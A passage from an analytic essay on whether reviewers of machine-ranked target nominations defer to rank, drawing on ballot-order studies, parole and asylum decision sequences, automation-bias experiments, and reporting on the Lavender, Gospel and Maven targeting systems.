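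So part of the first-place advantage does not come from voters running out of votes, and that part might carry over to target review. Meredith and Salant suggest that people may think harder about the first name, or give more weight to the names at both ends of the list. In their data, the candidate in the middle did worst, winning 2.5 points less often than expected. Firoozi and Carney found that on lists of five or more, the last candidate also had an advantage, about half as large as the first candidate's. People who read from the top and stopped early would not favour the last name. If reviewers pay least attention to the middle of a queue sorted by confidence, they will neglect the borderline nominations.

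However, the remaining advantage may depend on candidates competing with each other. Supporting a second acceptable candidate can help to defeat the first, so voters with three votes may still be thinking about which person they most want to win. Propositions seldom compete this way, which makes them a better guide to what happens when people can approve everything they like.

### Yes or no to each proposition

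In California's raw results from 1958 to 2014, approval fell by about half a percentage point with each place down the ballot. Position alone may not explain this large drop, because less popular propositions were already nearer the bottom, just as weaker nominations are in a sorted queue. For most of that time, state law listed proposals from the legislature before those from citizens' petitions, and voters passed 72% of the legislature's proposals and only 37% of the citizens'.

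Matsusaka (2016) dealt with this problem in two ways. Texas has drawn the order of its propositions by lot since 1986, so Matsusaka could directly compare approval at different ballot positions for 240 propositions up to 2015. In California, Matsusaka compared the vote on 242 propositions with a poll taken before each election. The poll usually covered only some of the propositions and often asked about them in a different order. If a low position on the ballot reduces approval, propositions near the bottom should fall further short of their poll results than those near the top.

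Neither state showed a clear advantage for propositions near the top of the ballot. Each place further down was associated with a loss of 0.03 points in Texas and 0.07 points in California, and both figures could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 0.3 points per place in either state, or roughly 3 points between the first proposition and the eleventh. Matsusaka also found no reliable evidence of the special first-place advantage seen in candidate elections.

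In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) did find an effect in San Diego County. Neighbouring areas there vote on different numbers of local contests, so they could compare votes on the same proposition when it was, say, the 15th decision on one person's ballot and the 18th on another's. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to leave a question blank and more likely to take a shortcut. On propositions, the shortcut was to vote for the status quo, which usually means "no". In candidate races, it was to pick the first name on the list.

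Each extra decision voters faced before reaching a proposition reduced its "yes" vote by about 0.12 points. That effect is small, but it accumulates over a long ballot, and Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, 6% of the propositions would have passed rather than failed. Matsusaka is sceptical of the 6% because it applies to propositions placed at the top of the ballot, ahead of every candidate race, and no proposition in the data appeared there.

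The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Matsusaka's margins of error are wide enough to include a loss of 0.12 points per place in California and in the simplest comparison for Texas. Matsusaka also measured the effect of moving a proposition up or down among other propositions, while Augenblick and Nicholson measured the effect of the whole block of propositions coming later.

Two surveys tested order directly. Binder and Kousser (2014) asked Florida voters about five propositions, two of them hypothetical, in varying order. Some propositions did better when they came first and others when they came last. Bechard, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2024), in *Voter Approval of Bond Referendums*, found a much larger effect. They showed 732 people in the waiting rooms of Rhode Island's motor vehicle offices a made-up ballot with one, three or five bonds, and randomised the bonds' number,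 order and cost. Among people who saw five bonds, approval fell by 2.76 points with each place down the ballot, after allowing for the type of bond and its cost.

| Study | What moved | Change in approval per place | Change over four places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsusaka, Texas | A proposition among other propositions | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| Matsusaka, California | A proposition among other propositions | −0.07 | −0.3 |
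| Augenblick and Nicholson | The whole block of propositions | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| Bechard and colleagues | A bond among other bonds | −2.76 | −11.0 |

### Why the Rhode Island effect was so large

Chance may explain part of the difference. Only about a quarter of the respondents saw five bonds, so the 2.76 figure comes from roughly 180 people. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about 2 points either way, but even the low end of that range is more than twice the largest loss that fits Matsusaka's data.

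Another likely cause is how much people knew beforehand. Real voters may have heard about a proposition for weeks, and some arrive having already decided. The people in the waiting rooms had only a title, a price and a short description. Order matters more in candidate elections when voters know little, and the same may be true here. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Texas propositions are often technical amendments in low-turnout elections, and order made no detectable difference there.

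A third possibility is that blank answers hide the effect in real elections. Matsusaka's approval rate is the share of "yes" votes among people who answered the question. Suppose 5% of voters leave a question blank when it is at the top of the ballot and 20% do when it is at the bottom. If 60% of those who answer vote yes in both places, the approval rate is 60% in both, and the extra blanks at the bottom don't change it.

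Now suppose everyone has to answer, and those who would have left a blank all press "no". Approval is 57% at the top and 48% at the bottom. If they all press "yes", it is 62% at the top and 68% at the bottom. The same loss of attention can therefore produce no position effect, a fall of 9 points or a rise of 6 points, depending on what happens to the blanks. The Rhode Island survey prompted people who skipped a question, and Bechard and colleagues dropped anyone who had left a bond unanswered, so their respondents were closer to a reviewer who must give every nomination a verdict.

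Those respondents are unlikely to have turned against the lower bonds because they were tired, since the whole survey took about five minutes. Bechard and colleagues suggest that people may tire of approving one item of spending after another, or may keep a budget in mind. Their data count against a budget in dollars, because the total cost of the other bonds on the ballot had no detectable effect. But people might still limit how many bonds they approve. Approval was about the same in the first two positions, lower in the third, and lower again in the fourth and fifth, which were about equal. This is roughly what we would expect if people felt able to approve two or three bonds. If so, the bonds were competing with each other after all, and a reviewer with no such limit would show a smaller effect.

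Results from California don't support rationing, however. In a 1994 poll that Matsusaka describes, 832 people answered questions about four bonds. Half heard the bonds in random order and half in ballot order. If each place down the ballot had lowered support by 2.76 points, the first bond should have done about 4 points better in ballot order than in random order, and the last about 4 points worse. Instead, the first did 0.2 points worse and the last did 4.8 points better. Among 55 real bond propositions, those that came after more bonds also did slightly better relative to their polls. The people in the poll heard one question at a time, while the people in Rhode Island saw the whole ballot on one screen and could weigh the bonds against each other. That may be the most useful difference for anyone designing a review system, because reviewers are more likely to compare nominations when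 they see ten side by side than when they see one file at a time.

The effects also varied by type of bond. A bond for affordable housing lost 3.7 to 3.9 points with each place down the ballot but was not noticeably affected by the number of bonds. A bond for land conservation lost 13.5 points when it shared the ballot with two other bonds and 23.5 points when it shared it with four. A single average effect of position may therefore not describe any particular item well.

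### Longer lists and the pull of "no"

Matsusaka also found that propositions do worse on long ballots, whatever their position on the ballot. Each additional proposition was associated with a loss of 0.4 points for every proposition on the ballot in Texas and 0.3 points in California. If overload is the cause, it is puzzling that the last propositions did not lose more than the first.

One possible explanation is that voters don't work through the ballot in order. They may vote first on the propositions they care about, wherever they appear, and then reject the rest. A longer ballot leaves more to reject, but the rejections are spread over the whole list. In a review queue, a reviewer with the same habit would pick out the familiar vehicles first and hurry through everything else. Many files would go unread, but the approval rate could still be the same at every rank. This is less likely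 if the system opens the files one by one.

Ballot length may not be the cause. Texas and California did not assign it at random, and a long ballot may include more weak proposals. *Overstrained Citizens?* (2019), a study of more than 3,500 propositions in Switzerland, is more reassuring about long ballots. It found that voters knew less about national propositions when many regional ones were on the same ballot, but on its other measures it found no consistent sign that a large number of propositions made decisions worse.

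One theory of why tired or confused voters vote no, rather than voting yes or abstaining, is that people look first for reasons to support a proposal and find fewer when they are tired. Another is that a new law seems riskier than leaving things alone, and tired people prefer the safe choice. Either could apply without a ranked list. *Complex ballot propositions, individual voting behavior, and status quo bias* found that Swiss voters were more likely to reject propositions that took longer to explain in the official booklet. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure of complexity was associated with a 5.3-point increase in rejection, though the effect was smaller after correcting for who chose to vote.

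For a target reviewer, it is less clear which answer is the safe one. Rejecting a nomination preserves the status quo, much like voting down a new law. But if the unit approves most nominations and has to justify each rejection in writing, approval may feel normal and rejection risky. A tired reviewer could then drift towards approval. As with unread items, the direction of the drift depends on the default outcome.

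### What a place on the ballot tells voters

Trust in a ranker can explain position bias only if people believe the list was ranked by quality. A lottery sets the order in California's candidate races and on Texas's propositions, so a high place is unrelated to quality. Where the law sets the order, it is usually based on the type of proposition or the date it qualified. Some voters may not know this and may assume that the first name is the leading candidate. Ho and Imai note that this assumption can be correct, since many states list the major parties first. But nobody tells voters that an expert or a machine has put the best proposition at the top.

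Ballots therefore mainly test the effects of attention and fatigue, with little influence from authority. On real propositions, where competition is also weak, the position effect is at most a few tenths of a point per place. This suggests that neither reading down a list nor making a series of decisions is enough to cause a large position effect in yes-or-no verdicts, at least when people may skip a question. A larger effect in a review queue would need another source, such as trust in the machine's ranking, a cap on approvals, or software that records verdicts on unread files.

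The comparison is limited because a reviewer's shift lasts hours, rather than the minutes it takes to fill out a ballot. Voters also already have opinions, while a reviewer may know nothing about a nomination before opening the file.

### Professionals deciding case after case

Interviewers and judges are closer to target reviewers in that they work for hours, see each case more or less fresh, and have to decide it.

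Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025) studied admission and hiring interviews in which candidates were assigned to interviewers and time slots almost at random. Interviewers rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were stronger, and the candidate immediately before had the largest effect. This is the contrast effect found in the laboratory, but here it occurred among trained interviewers and changed who was admitted or hired. Interviewers who know that places are limited may also be rationing their recommendations, so the effect might be smaller for a reviewer who can approve any number of items.

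Plonsky and colleagues (2023) looked for drift over whole sequences of decisions, using about 386,000 asylum decisions by US immigration judges and about 21,000 verdicts by 18th-century London juries. In both, decisions became more lenient as the sequence went on. Fatigue is a poor explanation, because the trend continued across breaks, when people should have recovered, and was stronger among more experienced decision-makers.

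Plonsky and colleagues suggest that people want to be consistent, or at least to appear consistent. A judge who has granted one claim may find it awkward to refuse a similar one later, especially if the claimant is likely to challenge the refusal. Each favourable decision then makes the next one a little more likely. In target review, the direction of the drift would depend on which mistakes superiors question. If they ask why a reviewer rejected a nomination that later proved valid, the reviewer may become more willing to approve. If they investigate wrongful strikes but never check rejections, the drift could be towards rejection.

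The most famous study of case order found that decisions became harsher as a session went on. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that mentally tired judges fall back on the easier decision, leaving the prisoner where they are.

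An effect that large would make case order matter more than almost anything about the case. Critics soon questioned whether the cases at the end of a session were like those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect remained after they controlled for this.

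Glöckner (2016) raised a different objection, which would apply even if the cases arrived in random order. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones. A judge who can guess how long the next case will take may avoid starting a long one just before a break, so the last cases heard in a session would be mostly quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that a judge who never tires could produce a decline of similar size in this way.

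Suppose, for example, that half of all prisoners deserve parole, that a favourable ruling takes ten minutes and a refusal takes five, and that each session lasts up to twenty minutes. The judge hears cases in random order, always decides correctly, and ends the session early if the next case won't fit in the time left.

| Place in the session | Share of possible sessions that get this far | Favourable rulings |
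|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% |
| Second | 100% | 50% |
| Third | 50% | 25% |
| Fourth | 6% | 0% |

A session reaches a fourth case only if the first three were refusals. Five minutes then remain, which is only enough time for another refusal. The favourable rate therefore falls from 50% to zero, even though the judge treats every prisoner alike. A prisoner whose case doesn't fit is heard first after the break.

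Records of target review could be misleading in the same way. If approving a nomination takes more paperwork than rejecting it, reviewers near the end of a shift may leave the likely approvals for the next team and process the easy rejections. The approval rate in the log would then fall towards the end of each shift, and an analyst might blame fatigue. To avoid this error, the analyst should compare nominations by their position in the queue before the shift began and include those the reviewers postponed.

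### Time in the shift and rank in the queue

Case sequences can show how a decision depends on the case before it, and whether a person's standard drifts over a day. They provide almost no evidence about whether people defer to a ranking. The judges and interviewers had not been told that an algorithm rated the first case strongest, so their results would look the same whether or not people trust algorithms.

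In these studies, a case's place is just when someone decides it. In a ranked queue, rank and time usually go together because the reviewer starts at the top. A trial could separate them, for example by having half the reviewers do an hour of unrelated screening before starting on the same queue. This would resemble the San Diego ballots, which changed how many decisions came before a proposition while keeping the propositions in the same order.

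| Change to the review | If the cause is fatigue | If the cause is contrast with recent items | If the cause is inferred ranker authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of unrelated work first | Verdicts change, even at rank 1 | No change | No change |
| A break halfway down the queue | Verdicts return towards those at the start | Contrast weakens for the next few items | No change |
| Some reviewers start halfway down, then return to the top | The effect follows time spent working | The effect follows the quality of recent items | The effect stays with rank |

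The predictions simplify how real reviewers behave. Tired reviewers may rely more on the machine's ranking, just as tired voters relied more on the first name in a candidate race. In that case, the hour of unrelated work would also strengthen the authority effect. In the trial, the extra work would then widen the gap in approval rates between equally good nominations at the top and bottom, instead of moving both rates in the same direction.

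## Experiments with machine advice on single items

The voters, judges and interviewers in those studies had no advice from a machine. In other experiments, people judged items one at a time with a machine's assessment in front of them. Most of them saw a recommendation to accept or reject the item, which is a much more explicit signal than its position in a list.

### What a verdict, a score and a rank convey

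A review system can show its assessment of a nomination as a verdict ("approve"), a score (87%), or a printed rank ("3 of 200"), or only through the nomination's position in the list.

An explicit verdict depends on an approval threshold that someone else chose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to assess entries to a health innovation competition. They converted its confidence scores into "pass" or "fail" by requiring at least 75% on every criterion, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They call the figure somewhat arbitrary. An entry that scored 70% on one criterion reached the human screeners marked "fail", but it might have passed in a competition with fewer entries. A screener who sees the 70% can apply their own threshold.

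A rank has no threshold, so a reviewer has to know roughly how many nominations on the list are valid before using a rank to decide on approval. In a list of 200, the nomination at rank 20 is very probably invalid if only five are valid, however good the machine is, but very probably valid if 150 are.

With that knowledge, however, a rank can be stronger evidence than a verdict. Suppose the machine marks the top 100 of the 200 nominations "approve", and 80 of them are valid, including 19 of the first 20 but only 12 of those at ranks 81 to 100. Given only the verdict, each approved nomination has an 80% chance of being valid. Given the rank as well, the chance is 95% for the first 20 and 60% for the last 20. So there is no rule that people ought to respond less to a rank than to a verdict, and whether they do has to be tested.

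A reviewer who knows how the list was sorted can learn the same thing from a file's position as from a printed rank, but the position is easier to ignore. If the software opens files one at a time, a reviewer two hours into a shift may not know whether the current file is number 60 or number 90 unless the screen shows it.

### Advice after a first answer

In some experiments, people must commit to an answer before they see the advice, so they can't use it in place of their own first look at the item, although they may look less carefully if they expect help. A changed answer is therefore fairly good evidence of deference.

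Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran such a study with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. A teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People received no advice in a ninth of the rounds.

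People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate must be higher when the advice contradicted their first answer, because in many rounds the advice matched that answer and gave them no reason to switch. They switched most often for the human analyst when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but more often for the AI when it said that testing was still under way. The description itself changed the switching rate by less than 2 percentage points.

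Many of these people could hardly do the task. In five practice rounds with nothing hidden and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so their switching is weak evidence of how a reviewer who can read an image would behave.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, gives some reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the general public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would do such work. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the others. In the easier rounds, where everyone could in principle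 check the answer, cadets were predicted to follow wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because those rates seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the wrong advice matched the person's own wrong answer. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about four in nine came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. A person can switch to a wrong answer on AI advice only if their first answer was right. If the practice scores are a fair guide to how often first answers were right, the cadets switched about 11% of the time when wrong advice contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

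The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure would include people who kept a correct answer because the AI had confirmed it.

Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The matched members of the public switched about equally often under both descriptions. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but so might the academy's admissions choices or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. The cadets were also answering a twelve-minute survey for a small course bonus, which is quite different from working a shift.

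### Simulated decisions to kill

The most alarming numbers come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants first saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

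| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Went against their first answer on whether to fire | 62% | 67% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. It disagreed on half of the trials, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly half as much as the table shows for those trials.

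These experiments don't show that people will approve strikes on a machine's word two times out of three. The researchers had tuned the task to make participants feel unsure, and participants never learned whether any answer was right. The symbol had also disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants who doubted the robot could rely only on their own memory, which they knew to be poor, whereas a target reviewer who disagrees with the machine can open the image again. In the online experiment, people also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies need people with relevant expertise.

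Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, while those who gave in had been 49% confident. The advice therefore mattered most in borderline cases. It acted much like a shift in the decision threshold for each item, lowering the evidence needed for whichever answer the robot gave. Because the robot chose at random, these shifts only added noise, and students became worse at telling enemies from civilians.

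In both experiments, participants were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". If reviewers behave similarly, machine advice will be more likely to change their minds against a strike than in favor of one.

### Advice on the screen from the start

Most review software would show its assessment alongside the file. This advice can change the reviewer's verdict, reduce how much the reviewer checks, or both. Distinguishing these effects requires items with known right answers and a group that gets no advice. Benk and Miller's word-list experiment had both, and it found a change in threshold but not in discrimination. The larger field studies lack either the known answers or the group without advice.

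Lane and colleagues recruited 228 people to screen 48 real entries to the health competition, run by MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. Seventy-two of the screeners had some expertise, as staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person screened entries under two of three conditions: no AI advice, a bare pass or fail for each criterion, or a pass or fail with GPT-4's written reasons. The comparison is strong because it covers the same entries with and without advice. The table gives the share of entries that screeners passed.

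| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice shown | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion, such as having a prototype | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement, such as overall quality | 76% | 56% | 45% |

A "pass" raised the log-odds of approval by about 0.7, and a "fail" lowered them by 0.9 to 1.4. The earlier examples of inferred ranker authority used a shift of 1 in either direction, which is therefore realistic for an explicit verdict on each item but rather large for a position in a list.

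It is unclear whether the advice replaced the screeners' own reading. They spent about the same time on each entry in all three conditions, but a two-and-a-half-minute countdown probably pushed everyone towards the same pace. Mouse clicks differed only slightly between conditions. Screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule a factual "fail" that came with reasons. Reading may have exposed the machine's mistakes, or people who already doubted the machine may have looked for grounds to overrule it.

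The experiment cannot measure discrimination directly because nobody knew for certain which entries deserved to pass. External judges later rated the entries for quality. Screeners who saw only the machine's verdicts chose higher-rated entries than those who saw no advice. Screeners who also saw written reasons did worse than the verdict-only group, even though they followed the machine more often on matters of judgement. Expertise made no detectable difference to the overall effect of the advice, unlike among the cadets.

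### Abstracts and exam marks

Screening scientific abstracts for a literature review is close to target review in form, because each abstract gets its own verdict. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 people screened abstracts. The three samples were graduate students in Western countries, people with bachelor's degrees in Asia, and Western professionals. Some participants saw AI recommendations, some saw AI disapprovals, and some saw no AI input. Each person judged abstracts under three conditions: with a prestigious journal's name, with an obscure journal's name, and with no journal named.

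The AI's appraisals swayed decisions strongly in all three samples. The journal names had a limited influence, mainly leading people to include irrelevant abstracts that carried a prestigious journal name.

The weaker of these two results is the more interesting one for a ranked queue, because a journal's name works somewhat like a high rank. It suggests quality without stating a verdict on the item. The same people who followed explicit appraisals largely ignored the journal's name. Where it had an effect, it helped bad items more than good ones, as a lower threshold would when people already accept most of the good ones. However, the comparison may understate the effect of rank, because a famous journal publishes many papers that are irrelevant to a particular review. Its name is therefore poor evidence of relevance, whereas a ranking by machine confidence is meant to be evidence of what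 the reviewer has to decide.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the best experiment here on scores, in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either an AI or a colleague. The mark was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. A checklist showed them which of the student's five answers were correct.

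When the work deserved 8, teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label added 0.3 points to the error. When the work deserved 2, the average error was 1.9 points with a colleague's 5 and 1.8 points with an AI's, a difference that could easily be chance.

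If the AI label had only made teachers check less, they should have left more of both errors uncorrected. If it had made them mark slightly lower, their marks should have been further from a fair mark of 8 and closer to a fair mark of 2. The estimates fit lower marking better than less checking, but this reading is tentative because the estimate for work that deserved a 2 is imprecise enough to allow an effect of up to 0.4 points in the opposite direction.

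Goulas and colleagues instead propose that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand because its harshness made the AI seem competent. Their evidence is hard to follow. They attribute most of the effect to the AI label raising teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, yet they report that teachers thought the human grader was more able in both situations. They also collected these opinions after the teachers had chosen a mark, when the teachers may have been justifying their choice.

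The experiment had no group that saw the work without a mark, so it compares trust in an AI with trust in a colleague but does not measure the full effect of seeing a mark. That effect could be considerable, since working teachers with the correct answers in front of them still gave marks that were off by well over a point. Some of that error may be kindness, as several teachers commented that a mark should take account of illness or a hard home life. The AI label had its clearest effect among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

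### When saying no takes more work

A reviewer's willingness to disagree also depends on how much effort disagreeing takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked ten figures for carbon emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as incorrect, and some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged one. Those who did engaged less with the task and accepted more of the wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

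The extra work of typing corrections could have had two effects, neither of which depends on rank. People may let an error they have spotted pass to avoid the typing, which is a change of threshold. They may also avoid looking for errors in the first place, which is a change in examination. Either could happen in a target queue where rejecting a nomination requires a written justification and approving it takes one click.

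Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, which tests whether a machine's early record affects people's later verdicts. A queue sorted with the strongest nominations first would itself create a good early record, giving the reviewer an overly favourable first impression of the machine.

### Professionals who overrode the machine

Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is hard to reconcile with uniform deference. Workers there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20. Cases also got a "mandatory" label if the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop them. The county later found that a fault had been feeding the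 tool wrong data, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what the workers had done.

The workers used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of cases, probably because the county's budget allowed no more, but they investigated more of the riskiest cases and fewer of the rest. Among cases that qualified for a mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Part of this rise may be because dropping a labelled case required a supervisor's approval, which made it more trouble. The fixed budget left little room for the average threshold to move, so the tool mostly changed which cases passed the threshold.

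Workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Among cases that should have had a mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Later events suggest that they were right. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

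Workers were less resistant to scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that showed a mandatory label and 57% of those that showed one by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers noticed inflated scores in the middle of the scale.

The machine's main fault made its database queries return zero, so it missed parts of a family's history. The workers could still see the correct records and had heard the call, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. A target reviewer who sees only the image the machine sees has no such independent information. The Pennsylvania evidence shows that professionals will overrule a machine when they have facts it lacks, but it gives much less reason to expect them to catch an error in evidence they share with it.

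Professionals can also trust a machine too little. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image. A reviewer may make both mistakes, generally discounting a machine's advice but still being too sure of a verdict when the machine's prediction matches it.

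The direction of the advice seems to matter as well as its source. GPT-4's "fail" moved screeners more than its "pass", the Greek teachers let harsh AI marks stand more readily than harsh human ones, and people in the drone simulation gave up an "enemy" identification more easily than a "civilian" one. In Pennsylvania, however, workers overrode low scores rather than high ones. Following a low score there meant leaving a child in possible danger, so people may be resisting advice that could lead to the mistake they most fear. In a target queue, a low place would then influence reviewers more than a high one if they mainly fear a wrongful strike, and less if they mainly fear missing a launcher.

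### From a verdict to a place in the list

None of these experiments changed only an item's rank. Two experiments covered earlier come close. Sakai and colleagues changed the order of documents that people judged one by one, but did not tell them what the order meant. Fong and colleagues told some people that the order was random, but had them choose a single product. A direct test would tell people what the order means and have them judge each item separately.

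Until someone reports such a test, experiments with explicit advice are the nearest substitute, and they probably overstate the effect of order alone. One reason is that a rank is not a recommendation to approve or reject. In the aircraft and drone tasks, people gave way after hearing that the adviser disagreed with them. A reviewer who approves the nomination at rank 150 has not gone against any recommendation, so if the nomination turns out to be invalid, there is no embarrassing record of the reviewer overruling a written "reject".

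An explicit verdict is also harder to overlook than an item's position, because it appears beside every item, while a reviewer may lose track of an item's place or never learn how the list was sorted. The reviewer can also follow a verdict without any idea of how many valid nominations the list contains.

Some reasons point the other way, though they seem weaker. Participants in the shopping game seem to have picked up a habit of favouring the top without noticing it, and people can't question such a habit as they can question advice they notice. Real ranking systems should also earn more trust than the advisers in these experiments, several of which were right only by chance. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A ranking that has been right for months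 could therefore influence people more than a robot they have just met.

Suppose rank has half the effect assumed in the worked examples, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of approval at the top of the list and subtracting 0.5 at the bottom. The reviewer who normally approves 90% of valid nominations and 20% of invalid ones would then approve 94% and 29% at the top, and 85% and 13% at the bottom. Averages over a whole queue could easily hide this effect, particularly in a sorted list, where contrast with neighbouring items would cancel about half of it.

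An experiment could test for a position effect by placing the same invalid nominations at both ends of the list, among similar neighbours. About 100 independent verdicts at each end would usually be enough to distinguish 29% from 13%. In practice, the experiment would need somewhat more, because verdicts from the same reviewer tend to be similar. Additional groups could see the same nominations with a printed rank, a score or an explicit recommendation, to show how much of the deference found in existing experiments remains when the signal is weaker.

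## Accounts of how target review is done

The main public accounts of real target review partly describe how people work with three systems, but they contain no experiment of that kind and no approval rates. Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to intelligence officers, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. The Gospel, also called Habsora, proposes buildings and other sites for Israel to strike. Maven Smart System is the American platform from the opening example.

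Most of the detail about the Israeli systems comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes some of it. Accounts of Maven come mainly from officials and from research institutes with access to its documents, users and exercises. These accounts describe the software in much more detail than the target review.

| Question | Lavender | The Gospel | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
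| Does every nomination get its own verdict? | The military says yes; some anonymous officers describe a token check or none | The military says yes | Humans validate the AI's labels, but it is unknown whether every label gets a verdict |
| Can reviewers see a score or rank? | Anonymous officers say scores exist; unknown whether reviewers saw them | Unknown | Unknown; one trade-press report mentions a prioritised list for commanders |
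| How long does a review take? | 20 seconds to five hours, according to anonymous officers | Three minutes to five hours, according to anonymous sources | Unknown |
| What happens to unreviewed items? | Some units treated a listing as confirmation, according to anonymous officers | Unknown | In public demonstrations, a strike follows only if a user selects the item |
| Is there a quota? | Anonymous officers describe daily targets in many intelligence units | Same reports, not specific to this system | Unknown |
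| How many people must approve? | At least an analyst and an officer, according to the military and an intelligence official | Same | The chain of command; number unknown |

### Lavender's scores and the 20-second check

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian site +972 Magazine. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and people above a certain threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names.

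The process seems to have included a ranking. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military data science centre said of a similar system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." But Abraham does not report that reviewers saw anyone's rating, or that their lists were sorted from highest to lowest. A threshold reduces a ranking to a yes-or-no result, as the 75% rule did for GPT-4's assessments of competition entries. Reviewers who know only that Lavender marked someone can't tell whether that person was near the top of the ranking or barely above the threshold.

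This matters because the threshold varied. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The army had approved sweeping use of the system after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. Suppose that 900 of the first 1,000 people marked are militants, and that lowering the threshold adds 500 people, of whom only 300, or 60%, are militants. A reviewer who has heard the 90% figure and sees no ratings will treat the added people like everyone else. Showing the ratings could make reviewers more careful with the added people, but it could also make them less careful with those rated highest.

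B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, dozens of times a day, to confirm that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the militant groups' armed wings have no women. A separate check covered the expected harm to civilians. The 20-second check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said that errors involving phones were common.

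If this account is right, reviewers hardly examined most of these nominations. That doesn't establish position bias, because they may have neglected every rank equally. If reviewers spend the same 20 seconds on every man on the list and then approve him, the approval formula gives a rate close to 100% at every rank. In a list of 100 men, 90 of them militants, these reviewers would approve all ten civilians, while the careful reviewer from the earlier examples would approve two.

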